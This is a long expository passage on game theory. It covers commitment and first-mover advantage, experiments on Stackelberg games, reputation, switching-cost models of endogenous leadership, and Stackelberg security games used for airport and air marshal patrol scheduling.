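| | Follower chooses Small | Follower chooses Medium |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses Large** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader chooses Medium** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

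The experimenters gave the actions neutral labels. In the sessions with noise, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, hid it in an envelope and drew a numbered chip from an urn of 100. The experimenters then wrote a report of the choice on the outside, which was false if the chip was number 100 in one session, or 91 to 100 in another. The follower read the report, wrote down a reply and only then opened the envelope. A third group played with perfect observation. Each group had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. Huck and Müller later ran a ten-round session with 22 more students and a 10% error rate.

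| Chance of a wrong report | Rounds | Leaders choosing Large in the first round | Leaders choosing Large in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicted play poorly except in the first round with 10% errors, when most leaders chose Medium. It also predicts that followers will ignore reports and always choose Medium, but they chose Medium after only 16 of 212 "Large" reports (7.5%). Followers who could see that the leader had chosen Large responded with Medium slightly more often, 10.4% of the time. Leaders seem to have learned that followers believed the reports, and then exploited this.

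Leaders did worse at exploiting their position when followers could see the commitment perfectly. Huck and Müller suspected that students in this group got bored with the simple game and tried something else, though some may have wanted a fairer division.

The evidence for van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium is weaker than the evidence against Bagwell's pure one. The leaders' choices in the last rounds are consistent with the mixed equilibrium. But it also predicts how often followers will disbelieve a "Medium" report, and there were too few of those reports to test that well. A follower who believed every report would have behaved almost the same way. The version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability* published in 2000 reports four treatments and also finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

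Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer summarise related experiments. In a 2004 experiment by Morgan and Várdy, followers had to pay a fee to see the leader's move. Leaders kept their advantage when the fee was low and lost it when the fee was high. In experiments where followers sometimes could not see the leader's move, leaders did at least as well when the move was more likely to be seen, roughly as the theory predicts.

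### Testing Stackelberg's market

In these experiments, each player had only two choices. *Stackelberg Beats Cournot* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2001) instead let firms choose from a range of quantities, and compared markets where one firm led with markets where both chose simultaneously. Subjects kept the same partner in some sessions and met a new one each round in others.

Markets with a leader produced more in total under both arrangements, as Stackelberg's model predicts. Higher output is also more efficient. In the earlier quantity duopoly, the two firms and their customers together gain 6,400 from Cournot's 80 units and 6,750 from Stackelberg's 90, out of a possible 7,200. When the firms chose simultaneously, subjects with changing partners settled on Cournot's outcome, while those with fixed partners partly colluded.

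The leaders gained less than the model predicts because followers often punished them for producing a large quantity. In the same duopoly, a follower who answers 60 units with 40 instead of 30 gives up 100 of its own profit and reduces the leader's from 1,800 to 1,200. The leader would have earned 1,600 by producing 40 itself. Given how followers behaved, the experimental leaders would also have earned much more by producing less than Stackelberg's quantity.

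Some followers evidently cared about something besides their own profit, such as how it compared with the leader's. The Stackelberg calculation still works for such a follower, but the leader has to know the follower's preferences, because ranking the possible replies by the follower's profit alone predicts the wrong one.

### Reputation in place of commitment

A leader may also manage without a visible commitment if it meets many followers in turn. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved this in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989). In their model, one long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once. Each opponent sees the long-lived player's past actions but not its current one, so every round is a simultaneous game.

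Suppose a firm plays Bagwell's game against a new rival each year. In a single year, it can't do better than Medium, for a payoff of 4. But the rivals think there is a 1% chance that the firm is stubborn and will produce Large every year whatever happens. A firm that isn't stubborn can imitate one that is:

1. A rival chooses Small if it thinks the firm will produce Large with a probability above 1/2.
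2. If a rival chooses Medium instead, it must have put the probability of Large at 1/2 or less. When the firm then produces Large, later rivals at least double their estimate of the chance that it is stubborn.
3. Starting from 1%, six doublings bring that estimate to 64%. Every later rival then expects Large and chooses Small.
4. A firm that always produces Large therefore gets 3 in at most six years, and 5 in all the others.

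In any Nash equilibrium the firm does at least this well, since it could always imitate the stubborn firm. This guarantees it an average of 3 + 2*δ*⁶ a year, where *δ* is the value the firm places on a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now. If *δ* is 0.99, the guarantee is 4.88, close to the Stackelberg payoff of 5. If *δ* is 0.9, it is 4.06, barely more than the firm would get without a reputation, and if *δ* is 0.8, it is only 3.52, which is no use to the firm.

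The rivals need only a slight suspicion for this to work. If they put the chance of a stubborn firm at one in ten thousand, the firm faces at most 13 bad years. This limit also depends on the size of the rivals' payoffs. If a rival that chooses Medium against Large gets −8 instead of 1, it will choose Small as soon as the probability of Large exceeds 1/11, so the firm faces at most one bad year. These differences hardly matter for a very patient firm, because its guaranteed payoff approaches 5 for any rival payoffs with the same ranking.

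Besides patience, the result requires the rivals to think from the start that a stubborn firm is possible. They must also never see the firm give way, because one year of Medium would prove that it isn't stubborn. Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee assumes that a rival with several equally good replies to the firm's action picks the one that is worst for the firm, as in a weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

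The rivals must also be short-lived, or at least care only about the present. A rival who meets the firm every year might choose Medium even when it expects Large, taking a loss now in the hope that the firm will eventually back down.

Finally, the rivals need to see what the firm has done in the past. Fudenberg and Levine (1992) extended the result to past actions that rivals observe with error, provided the observations still reveal enough over time. A single mistaken observation doesn't cancel the firm's advantage here, because the rivals start out unsure what kind of firm they face and so have a reason to take the observations seriously. In some games, though, the leader's behaviour can stay hidden. A shop may plan to sell only good food, but customers who expect bad food stay away and never find out.

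## Leadership that comes from the cost of changing course

In most of the models so far, who can commit is fixed in advance and commitment is all or nothing. The football fan has no car, and the leading firm has already built its plant. But people can break most commitments if they accept a loss. Schelling's house buyer could still pay more than $16,000 if he was willing to lose his $5,000 bet.

*Switching Costs in Frequently Repeated Games* (Lipman and Wang, 2000) and *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) use the cost of changing course to explain which player leads. In both models, the players can keep changing course, but each change has a cost. The leader is the first player for whom backing down becomes too costly.

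### Commitment by degrees

Partial commitment is useful even when the roles are fixed. EPFL's *New Journal Article on the Value of Commitment*, a summary of Thomas Weber's research at the Swiss university, gives the example of a teacher who tells a student on Monday that he plans to hire her for a year starting Wednesday. If he signs the contract on Monday, she has no reason to work on Tuesday. If he promises nothing, she may not believe him. He can instead pay her on Monday for some of the year's work, so that changing his mind is costly but still possible.

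In *A continuum of commitment* (Weber, 2014), the first player chooses how much it will cost to change an announced action after the other player has responded. Both players can be better off if this cost is pure waste than if part of it goes to the other player.

According to *The 1.5th Mover Advantage* (Henkel, 2002), a player can gain by committing only partly when choices are strategic complements. In the price duopoly, for example, a firm that leads with a fixed price of 60 earns 3,150, and its follower charges 57 and earns 3,249. With partial commitment, the leader instead announces a price of 62 and can change it after the follower replies, at a cost of 9.

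Changing its price costs the leader 9. It will keep its price at 62 only if the follower charges at least 68, because if the follower charges less, the leader gains more than 9 by cutting its price. The follower can earn 3,196 by charging 68, or at most 3,150 by charging less and triggering a price cut. It therefore charges 68, and the leader earns 3,472, more than it could get by leading with a fixed price or by following. The leader's offer to hold its price is believable because changing it would cost 9.

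### A deadline and a rising cost

Henkel and Weber still assume which player announces first. In Caruana and Einav's model, the players take turns announcing what they intend to do at a fixed deadline, and each sees every earlier announcement. The rules are as follows:

- A player's first announcement is free, and so is repeating it.
- Changing an announcement has a cost, which starts at zero and rises steadily. By the deadline, it is more than any player could gain by changing.
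- Each player's payoff depends only on the two final actions, minus the costs that player has paid along the way.

One application is a market that opens on a known date, for example when a patent expires. A firm that decides late to enter pays more for machinery, and a firm that pulls out late gets less for the machinery it has already bought. Another application is choosing a film's release date.

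The model has a finite number of turns and no randomness, so backward induction solves it. It has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium unless some player is indifferent at some point.

### The entry game

Caruana and Einav illustrate the model with an incumbent firm and a possible entrant. The incumbent can fight, for instance by building extra capacity, and the entrant can enter or stay out. The incumbent's payoff is listed first.

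| | Entrant enters | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent fights** | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| **Incumbent doesn't fight** | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

If each firm acts only once, the order of moves decides the outcome. An entrant who moves first enters, and the incumbent doesn't fight, so they get 5 and 3. The result is the same if they choose simultaneously, because the incumbent does better by not fighting, whatever the entrant does. An incumbent who moves first fights, and the entrant stays out, so they get 10 and 0.

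In the full model, the firms alternate every 0.01 units of time until a deadline at time 20. Changing an announcement at time *t* costs *t*. Working backwards:

1. After time 10, neither firm changes anything. The most that either can gain from a change is 10, when the entrant leaves a market in which the incumbent is fighting.
2. Between times 5 and 10, that is the only change worth making. An entrant who faces a fight leaves at its next turn.
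3. Just before time 5, an incumbent who isn't fighting an entrant can expect 5. If it starts to fight, the entrant will leave and the incumbent will get 10. The gain of 5 is slightly more than the cost, so the incumbent fights.
4. An entrant in the market just before that turn foresees this. It leaves at once, because leaving after the fight starts would cost slightly more. For the same reason, entering doesn't pay at any earlier time.
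5. After time 5, the incumbent would no longer respond to entry by fighting. But by then it costs the entrant more than 5 to enter, and it would earn only 3.
6. The entrant therefore stays out from the beginning. The incumbent has no need to fight, and gets 12.

Neither firm ever changes its announcement, so neither bears the cost of changing it. The outcome differs from that of the one-shot game under any order of moves, and gives the incumbent more than the 10 it would get as a Stackelberg leader. The entrant would stay out if the incumbent committed to fight, but it also stays out if the incumbent remains able to start a fight for long enough.

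Economists had already explained how an incumbent could deter entry without fighting, but the 1982 explanations that Caruana and Einav cite relied on the entrant's uncertainty about the incumbent. In Caruana and Einav's own model, both firms are fully informed.

The equilibrium consists of a few stages, within which each firm's plan stays the same.

| Time | Changes the firms would make |
|---|---|
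| Before 2 | An incumbent who is fighting stops, and an entrant who is in the market leaves |
| 2 until just before 5 | An entrant who is in the market leaves |
| Incumbent's last turn before 5 | An incumbent who isn't fighting an entrant starts to fight |
| 5 to 10 | An entrant who faces a fight leaves |
| After 10 | None |

Caruana and Einav prove that a game with two players and two actions each has at most eight stages, however many turns the players get. In equilibrium, at most one player changes its announcement, and only once. Caruana and Einav call the players' gradual loss of flexibility a "commitment ladder", because players become bound to different actions at different times, and what binds one player can depend on what the other is doing.

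### A smaller loss for the entrant

If the entrant's loss in a fight falls from 10 to 2, it still ranks entering without a fight above staying out, and staying out above a fight.

If the incumbent is fighting and the entrant is in the market, each firm wants the other to give way. The entrant would gain 2 by leaving, so it won't leave after time 2. The incumbent would gain 3 by ending the fight, so it is willing to stop at any time before 3. Between times 2 and 3, the entrant can therefore wait for the incumbent to stop. The incumbent knows this and doesn't start a fight, so the entrant enters and the firms get 5 and 3.

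With the original loss of 10, the entrant would have given way, since it had 10 to gain by leaving and the incumbent had only 3 to gain by stopping. The outcome reverses if the entrant's loss is below 3. When the costs of changing course are equal, the firm with less to gain from backing down wins, because it is the first for which backing down isn't worth the cost.

Caruana and Einav apply this to the race between Boeing and Airbus to build a very large passenger aircraft. Both companies committed resources, but Boeing withdrew and Airbus launched the A380. Boeing already sold the 747, the closest substitute, so competition between two new giant aircraft would have hurt it more, which gave it more reason to withdraw. Caruana and Einav take this account from a 2002 study by Esty and Ghemawat and don't test it against other explanations.

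### Exact payoffs without any randomness

In the games with mixed strategies, the sizes of payoffs mattered because players had to compare lotteries. The entry game has no uncertainty, but changing a payoff can still reverse the outcome without changing how either firm ranks the final payoffs. This is because each firm weighs an improvement in its final payoff against the cost of obtaining it. Knowing that the entrant prefers staying out to fighting doesn't tell us whether it would pay 2.5 to leave a fight.

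The ordinal result from Stackelberg's duopoly still holds if we rank every combination of final outcome and costs by payoff after costs. That ranking determines the equilibrium. The ranking of the four outcomes in the table isn't enough, because it leaves out the costs.

Only the ratio of each player's payoffs to its own switching costs matters. If the entrant's switching costs were four times the incumbent's, its lower flexibility would make it the leader, and it would enter the market even with the original loss of 10. Leaving would cost it 4*t*, which exceeds 10 after time 2.5, while the incumbent would be willing to end the fight until time 3.

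The exact shape of the cost curve doesn't matter if both players have the same one. If changing course cost *t*² instead of *t*, the times when the firms stop being willing to back down would change, but their order wouldn't. This makes the model easier to apply, since an outsider may have some idea of two firms' profits but is unlikely to know how their costs of changing plans rise from week to week.

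### Four outcomes from one ranking

Caruana and Einav solve the entry game for general payoffs. The entrant loses *a* if the incumbent fights it and earns *b* otherwise. With an entrant in the market, the incumbent earns *d* by fighting and *D* by not fighting. Without one, it earns *m* by fighting and *M* by not fighting. All six numbers are positive, *M* > *m* > *D* > *d*, and *M* is also greater than *D* + *b*. Leaving aside exact ties, there are four possible outcomes:

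- **Entry without a fight.** This happens if *D* − *d* > *a*, so that the incumbent has more to gain from ending a fight than the entrant has from leaving one. In all the other cases, the entrant stays out.
- **A fight that lasts until the deadline.** This happens if *b* is greater than *M* − *m* and also greater than the smaller of *a* and *m* − *D*.
- **A fight that the incumbent later abandons.** This requires *b* < *M* − *m*. In addition, either *b* > *a*, or *b* > (*M* − *D*)/2 and the smaller of *a* and *m* − *D* is less than *M* − *m*.
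- **Neither a fight nor entry.** This happens in the remaining cases, including the original example.

Here "fight" means that the incumbent announces and prepares for a fight while no entrant is in the market. The incumbent's payoffs in the table below are 12, 6, 5 and 2, in the same order as before. The entrant's payoffs also keep their ranking throughout.

| Entrant's loss if fought | Entrant's profit if not fought | Outcome | Incumbent's net payoff | Entrant's net payoff |
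|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Entry, no fight | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | No entry, no fight | 12 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | No entry, incumbent stops fighting at time 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.5 | No entry, incumbent fights to the end | 6 | 0 |

The last three rows differ only in the entrant's profit from entering. If that profit is 3, the entrant no longer wants to enter from time 3 on. Until then, the incumbent could respond to entry by fighting, and stop once the entrant had left and could no longer return profitably. The incumbent would pay for two changes, but they would raise its payoff from 5 to 12, so the threat to fight is believable and the incumbent doesn't need to carry it out.

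If the entrant would earn a profit of 4, it is interested in entering until time 4, but the incumbent's threat to fight is believable only until time 3, when the two changes would cost 3 and 4. An unprepared incumbent would be open to entry between times 3 and 4. The incumbent therefore prepares to fight from the start, waits until time 4, and then pays 4 to stop. If the entrant would earn 6.5, the incumbent could not safely stop until time 6.5. Stopping would then cost more than the 6 it would gain, so it keeps fighting.

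### Starting with an action to abandon it later

The incumbent in the third row chooses a course it intends to leave. Caruana and Einav give a starker example, in which the first player chooses a row, the second chooses a column, and both players have the same switching costs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 13, 3 | 1, 10 |
| **Down** | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

The row player always does better with Up. In a one-shot game, the column player expects this and chooses Right, so the row player gets a payoff of 1.

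With switching costs, the row player starts with Down. If the column player chooses Right, the row player would gain only 1 by moving to Up, which isn't worth the switching cost after time 1. That would leave the column player with 0, so it chooses Left. If the row player then moved to Up, the column player would gain 7 by switching to Right, so the row player waits until the switching cost reaches 7. It then moves to Up and gets 13, or 6 after the switching cost. The column player gets 3 instead of the 10 it would get in the one-shot game.

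The row player waits until the column player can no longer change course. Delays like this usually come from uncertainty, since a player may wait to learn something, but here the row player has nothing to learn.

### Whether the order of moves matters

Caruana and Einav's main theorem is that, for almost all payoffs, the order and timing of turns make no difference if both players can revise their announcements often enough. They prove it for two players with two actions each and extend it to any finite number of actions under some restrictions on the costs.

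The theorem holds because a player's plans change only at a few moments, when a gain stops being worth its cost. If these moments differ between the two players, frequent turns let each of them act in between. If the entrant's loss is 2, the important gap runs from time 2 to time 3, and any schedule with enough turns in that gap gives the same result. If the loss were 2.99, the gap would run only from 2.99 to 3, so the firms would need much more frequent turns.

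The venue game is one of the exceptions. If each fan is at their own favourite venue, both gain exactly 2 by giving way, so both become unwilling to give way at the same moment. The order of turns can then decide where they meet, however frequent the turns are. Any small difference between the fans' payoffs removes this effect. Caruana and Einav (2005), in an earlier version of their article, found that exact equality can also matter in a market where two firms sell identical products. If the firms have the same switching costs, both charge the monopoly price, but any difference between those costs leads to perfect competition.

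The earlier version also argues, without a full proof, that the result survives if chance decides who can move at each moment. If the players always move simultaneously, other equilibria appear. Doraszelski and Escobar (2019), in *Protocol invariance and the timing of decisions in dynamic games*, found a similar result for another class of games, in which conditions change partly at random. When periods are short, these games have nearly the same equilibria whatever the order of moves within a period.

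With three players, the order of turns can matter however frequent the turns are. Suppose players 1 and 2 would each leave a certain position immediately, but in different directions. Player 3 can create this position, and would like the result if player 1 moved first but not if player 2 did. Player 3's choice therefore depends on who has the next turn, and shortening the time between turns doesn't change who that is.

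Some games with many players avoid this difficulty. *Multilateral bargaining with concession costs* (Caruana, Einav and Quint, 2005) describes one in which several players each demand a share of a fixed sum. If the demands exceed the sum at the deadline, nobody gets anything. The cost of lowering a demand rises over time.

If two identical players are dividing a dollar, neither will lower its demand below 50 cents once doing so costs more than 50 cents. A player who has asked for more has to lower its demand just before then, so both ask for 50 cents from the start. With any number of players, the division is set when their costs of lowering a demand add up to the whole sum, and each player's share equals its own cost at that moment. If one of three players has costs twice as high as each of the others, it gets half and they get a quarter each.

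The order of turns doesn't affect these shares when turns are frequent, but when they aren't, a player can gain a little by moving at the right moment. Caruana and colleagues suggest that rigid organisations may have an advantage because they find it harder to concede. Examples of such organisations are a company whose board is hard to convene and a shop whose clerks have no authority to cut prices.

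### Small costs in a repeated game

Lipman and Wang study players who earn payoffs throughout the game, as two competing shops do, instead of only at a deadline. The game lasts for a fixed time, divided into many short periods. The players choose simultaneously in each period and pay the same small fee each time they change their action. Near the end, too little time remains for a change to earn back its fee, so a constant fee has much the same effect as a rising cost.

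In the venue game, a player's incentive to "blink" is their gain from giving way. If the ballet fan's payoff from meeting at the football rises from 2 to 3, the ballet fan has more reason to blink. With switching costs, the only equilibrium is then for both fans to go to the football every time, whereas the repeated game without switching costs has many equilibria. The ballet fan does worse because they like meeting at the football more, even though their order of preferences is the same.

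Switching costs can also make cooperation possible. Suppose each of two players gets 4 per unit of time if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without switching costs, backward induction from the last period leads both players to defect throughout. With switching costs, a player who cheats on a cooperator gains 1 per unit of time, and the victim gains 2 per unit of time by defecting in return. Whenever enough time remains to make cheating worthwhile, enough also remains to make punishment worthwhile, so the players can cooperate throughout. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

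If a lone defector gets 7 instead of 5, the ranking of the payoffs is the same, but a player now gains 3 by cheating. Near the end, there is a time when one player would gain by cheating and the other would not gain by punishing it. Each player therefore wants to defect before the other does, and cooperation unravels back to the beginning.

Some threats are more complicated than refusing to change. The next game is one of Lipman and Wang's examples with one payoff changed from 4 to 2.

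| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 3, 10 | 2, 4 |

The column player wants the row player to choose Down, but the row player prefers Up if the column player chooses Left. The column player can get at most 4 by committing to a single column. It could get 7 by mixing the two columns evenly, if the row player, who would then be indifferent, chose Down. With small switching costs and short enough periods, it gets 10 because the row player chooses Down from the start.

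The column player can threaten to answer Up with Right, and return to Left only when the row player moves to Down. While the row player stays at Up, the column player gains only 2 by returning to Left, but the row player gains 3 by moving to Down and bringing the column player back to Left. The row player therefore gives way first. The column player would have to pay two fees to carry out the threat, but its payoff would rise from 2 to 10.

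Whether this threat works throughout the game depends on a single short period. Just before the threat becomes believable, the row player can stay at Up for one more period and then give way, earning 5 and then 2, or give way at once and earn 3 in both periods. Waiting is better because it earns a total of 7 rather than 6. If the payoff of 2 were 0.5, the payoffs would still rank in the same order, but the row player would give way at once because waiting would earn only 5.5.

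This eagerness protects the row player earlier in the game. One period earlier, the column player knows that the row player is about to move to Down anyway, so it has no reason to pay to switch to Right and back. Without the threat of that switch, the row player keeps playing Up. The players therefore play Up and Left until shortly before the end, then Down and Left.

Caruana and Einav point out that this makes Lipman and Wang's results sensitive to the exact timing of moves, because uneven gaps between periods can change these short-term incentives, however short the periods are. In Caruana and Einav's own model, a player's moves before the end of the game affect only its costs. The two models can therefore predict different outcomes for the same game. In Lipman and Wang's model, the row player who waited at Down until time 7 to collect 13 would earn nothing while waiting, so it would choose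 Up from the start. The column player would choose Right, and the row player would get a payoff of 1 throughout.

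## Guards and attackers: when only the order of the defender's payoffs counts

Police who protect an airport rarely have enough officers to guard every entrance. If they follow a routine, an attacker can watch for a few weeks and then attack an unguarded entrance. If they choose entrances at random each day, the attacker can learn only how often each one is guarded. In this game, the police are the leader and the attacker is the follower.

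In other games of this kind, the leader's best mix could depend on the sizes of both players' payoffs. In the basic game between guards and attackers, it depends on the sizes of the attacker's payoffs but hardly on those of the defender's. To calculate it, we need to know only that the defender does better, whichever target is attacked, if a guard is there.

### The security game and two systems built on it

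In a security game, a defender has a limited number of guards and an attacker picks one target. Each player's payoff depends only on which target the attacker picks and whether it has a guard. In an example from *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010), the defender gets 5 if the target has a guard and −20 if it doesn't, while the attacker gets −10 and 30. The game need not be zero-sum, because an attacker may gain publicity even if the police catch them.

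The defender's strategy can therefore be described by its coverage, the probability that each target has a guard. There are about 17 trillion ways to place 10 guards among 100 targets, but only 100 coverage probabilities. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) shows that choosing placements at random, with the right probabilities, can produce any coverage that adds up to the number of guards, provided that any guard can stand at any target.

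Two deployed systems use this model. ARMOR chooses which roads into Los Angeles International Airport get a checkpoint and which of its eight terminals get a dog patrol. The airport police began using it in August 2007, and by January 2009 its checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles. IRIS assigns armed officers of the US Federal Air Marshal Service to flights, and the service began limited use of it in October 2009. Both systems compute a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour.

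Security experts supply the payoffs. Entering them individually for a week's schedule of 2,571 flights would have required 10,284 numbers, so IRIS calculates them from features of the flights, which reduced the number of entries to 114 in one test.

Jain and colleagues could not run a controlled trial, because threats, traffic and everything else would have had to stay constant for months, so they compared checkpoint records. Police recorded 4 drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full calendar year, but the number of checkpoints also varied. The offences also involved people who happened to be carrying drugs, so they are weak evidence about an attacker who studies the checkpoints first.

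In simulations with the airport's own payoffs, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the defender an average payoff of 1.11, while six teams that chose terminals with equal probability gave −1.47. Six teams on ARMOR's schedule gave 4.41. The simulated attacker responds just as the model assumes, so ARMOR's schedule could not have done worse than equal probabilities with the same number of teams, and the simulations measure only how large the gain is if the model is right. A similar comparison for air marshals used real flights but invented payoffs, and equal probabilities did 19% worse in the largest region.

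Another simulation covered the airport's earlier practice, in which officers varied their checkpoints by hand but never put one in the same place two days in a row. Simulated attackers who looked for such patterns exploited them, and ARMOR's schedules gave the defender a higher average payoff. The Air Marshal Service evaluated IRIS internally before starting the pilot but did not publish its findings.

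### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard protects a monument and a power station. The attacker gains 4 from hitting the monument unguarded, 2 from hitting the power station unguarded, and nothing from hitting a guarded target. If the guard is at the monument with probability *c*, the attacker expects 4(1 − *c*) from the monument and 2*c* from the power station. These are equal when *c* = 2/3. The guard is then at the power station one time in three, and the attacker expects 4/3 from either target.

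This calculation leaves out the defender's payoffs. To see why they don't matter, compare two defenders. The first loses 9 if the monument is attacked while unguarded and 3 if the power station is attacked while unguarded. The second loses 3 at the monument and 9 at the power station. Neither loses anything if the guard is at the attacked target.

| Probability of a guard at the monument | Attacker's payoff at the monument | Attacker's payoff at the power station | Attacker hits | First defender's loss | Second defender's loss |
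|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Monument | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.20 | Monument | 3.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.66 | 1.36 | 1.32 | Monument | 3.06 | 1.02 |
| 0.67 | 1.32 | 1.34 | Power station | 2.01 | 6.03 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 | Power station | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | Power station | 3.00 | 9.00 |

While the attacker prefers the monument, more coverage there reduces either defender's loss. Once the attacker prefers the power station, more coverage at the monument takes the guard away from the place under attack. Both defenders therefore want *c* as close to 2/3 as possible, but on different sides. The first wants the attack on the power station, so it keeps *c* just above 2/3 and loses 2. The second wants the attack on the monument, so it keeps *c* just below 2/3 and loses 1. If ties break in the defender's favour, both choose exactly 2/3.

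A defender who spread its guard according to its own losses would do worse. The second defender, for example, would guard the power station three times in four, so the attacker would hit the monument and the loss would be 2.25 instead of 1.

The argument fails if the defender loses more from an attack on a guarded target than on an unguarded one. Suppose the second defender loses 3 if the monument is attacked without a guard, but 5 if it is attacked with one, because a gunfight breaks out. This defender does best by never guarding the monument and losing 3, since coverage of 2/3 would raise the expected loss to 4.33.

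The attacker's payoffs, by contrast, set the coverage directly. If the monument were worth 6 to the attacker, the guard would have to be there 3/4 of the time. If the first defender still thought it was worth 4, it would guard the monument only 2/3 of the time, suffer an attack there and lose 3 instead of 2.25. The best coverage is thus sensitive to the attacker's gains, which the defender can only estimate, but not to the defender's own losses, which it knows best.

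### The ORIGAMI algorithm

Kiekintveld and colleagues turned this reasoning into ORIGAMI, an algorithm for any number of targets. It takes the number of guards and the attacker's payoffs as input, but not the defender's payoffs.

1. Rank the targets by what the attacker gains if no guard is there, and start with no coverage anywhere.
2. Add coverage to the most attractive target until the attacker is indifferent between it and the second.
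3. Add coverage to both, keeping the attacker indifferent between them, until they are no better than the third. Continue down the list in the same way.
4. If there isn't enough coverage left to bring in the next target, divide the remainder among the targets already in the group so that the attacker stays indifferent. Each target's share is proportional to 1 divided by the difference a guard makes to the attacker there.
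5. Stop as soon as some target has a guard with certainty. The attacker can always collect the payoff for hitting that target, so extra coverage elsewhere can't push the attacker below it.

If there is also a bridge worth 1 to the attacker, the algorithm first gives the monument coverage of 1/2, which reduces its value to the attacker from 4 to 2 and makes the power station equally attractive. Making the bridge equally attractive too would take another 1/4 at the monument and 1/2 at the power station, but only half a guard remains. The algorithm therefore divides that half between the monument and the power station in the ratio 1 to 2, which gives the same total coverage of 2/3 and 1/3 as before. With a second guard, it can cover the bridge too.

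| | Coverage of the monument | Coverage of the power station | Coverage of the bridge | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 4/3 |
| Two guards | 6/7 | 5/7 | 3/7 | 4/7 |

With one guard, the bridge is never covered, but the attacker still prefers the other targets.

No other coverage is better for the defender. The attacker will hit only a target in the group. The group is as large as the guards allow, which gives the defender the widest choice when ties break in its favour. To gain, the defender would need more coverage on the attacked target, but it would have to take that coverage from another target in the group, and the attacker would then hit that one instead.

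The fifth step applies when the attacker gains from an attack even if it meets a guard. If the attacker gets 4 from the monument without a guard and 3 with one, guarding it permanently lowers its value to the attacker only to 3. The power station is worth 2, so the attacker never goes there and a second guard would serve no purpose.

ORIGAMI solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 guards in about an hour and a half, while the best earlier general method ran out of memory at about 20 targets. ARMOR, used by airport police, and IRIS, used by air marshals, rely on a slower, related method because the police may face several kinds of attacker and the marshals have to fly whole tours.

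### When the attacker cannot watch

An attacker may not be able to observe the guards, especially if they work undercover, and the game is then simultaneous. In Conitzer's game with Up and Down, the leader's best commitment was a mix it would never play in the simultaneous game, so a leader unsure whether the follower could observe the commitment would not know whether to play that mix.

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, showed that many security games avoid this dilemma. Their proof replaces the game with a zero-sum game in which the defender's payoffs are the attacker's with the sign reversed. The defender's best coverage in the zero-sum game, called a minimax strategy, keeps the attacker's highest payoff as low as possible. They proved that the defender's Nash equilibrium strategies in the original game are exactly these minimax strategies.

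The two games have the same equilibrium coverage because the attacker can compensate for the change in the defender's payoffs. The defender's gain from moving some coverage to a target is the probability of an attack there multiplied by the difference a guard makes to the defender's payoff. If the new payoffs double that difference at one target, an attacker who goes there half as often keeps the defender's gain the same. The attacker's own comparison of targets depends only on the coverage, which hasn't changed.

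In the simultaneous game with two targets, the attacker must therefore leave the defender indifferent between the two targets. The first defender saves 9 by being at the monument during an attack and 3 by being at the power station, so the attacker hits the monument one time in four. Against the second defender, the attacker hits it three times in four. The table adds a third defender, who loses 5 at the monument and 3 at the power station and so ranks the outcomes in the same order as the first.

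| | Defender loses 9 at the monument, 3 at the power station | Defender loses 3 and 9 | Defender loses 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard at the monument | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Target if the attacker can see the coverage | Power station | Monument | Monument |
| Defender's loss in that case | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Chance that the monument is the target if the attacker can't see the coverage | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
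| Defender's loss in that case | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.88 |

The coverage depends only on whether a guard helps at each target. How often an unsighted attacker hits each target depends on how much a guard helps there compared with elsewhere, so adding 100 to both of the defender's payoffs at the monument would not affect this. Which target a sighted attacker hits depends on the defender's expected payoff at each one, so the same 100 could change it. This is why the first and third defenders steer the attacker to different targets despite having the same ranking.

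The sizes of the defender's payoffs can also affect coverage in one special case, when the attacker's equilibrium payoff equals its payoff from attacking some target that is guarded. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a game with two guards where one target gives the attacker 4 without a guard and 3 with one, and another gives 5 without a guard and 2 with one. The first target is always guarded and the second must be guarded two-thirds of the time, which leaves a third of a guard to spare. This defender prefers an attack on the second target, so it must not put the spare coverage there, or the attacker would no longer be willing to attack it. A defender that preferred an attack on the first target could put the spare coverage on the second.

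Apart from that case, if each guard covers one target and the guards are identical, the defender has a single Stackelberg strategy, which is also its only Nash strategy. The attacker's payoff is the same in every equilibrium. The Nash equilibria are also interchangeable, so the players can pick strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. In the venue game, by contrast, two fans with different equilibria in mind can end up at different venues.

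Korzhyk and colleagues also consider guards who cover several targets at once, for example by patrolling a route. Every Stackelberg strategy is still a Nash strategy if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of it, say by skipping a stop. The proof supposes that the defender's best commitment leaves the attacker with more than the minimax payoff:

1. The defender could switch to a minimax strategy, which leaves the attacker with less at every target.
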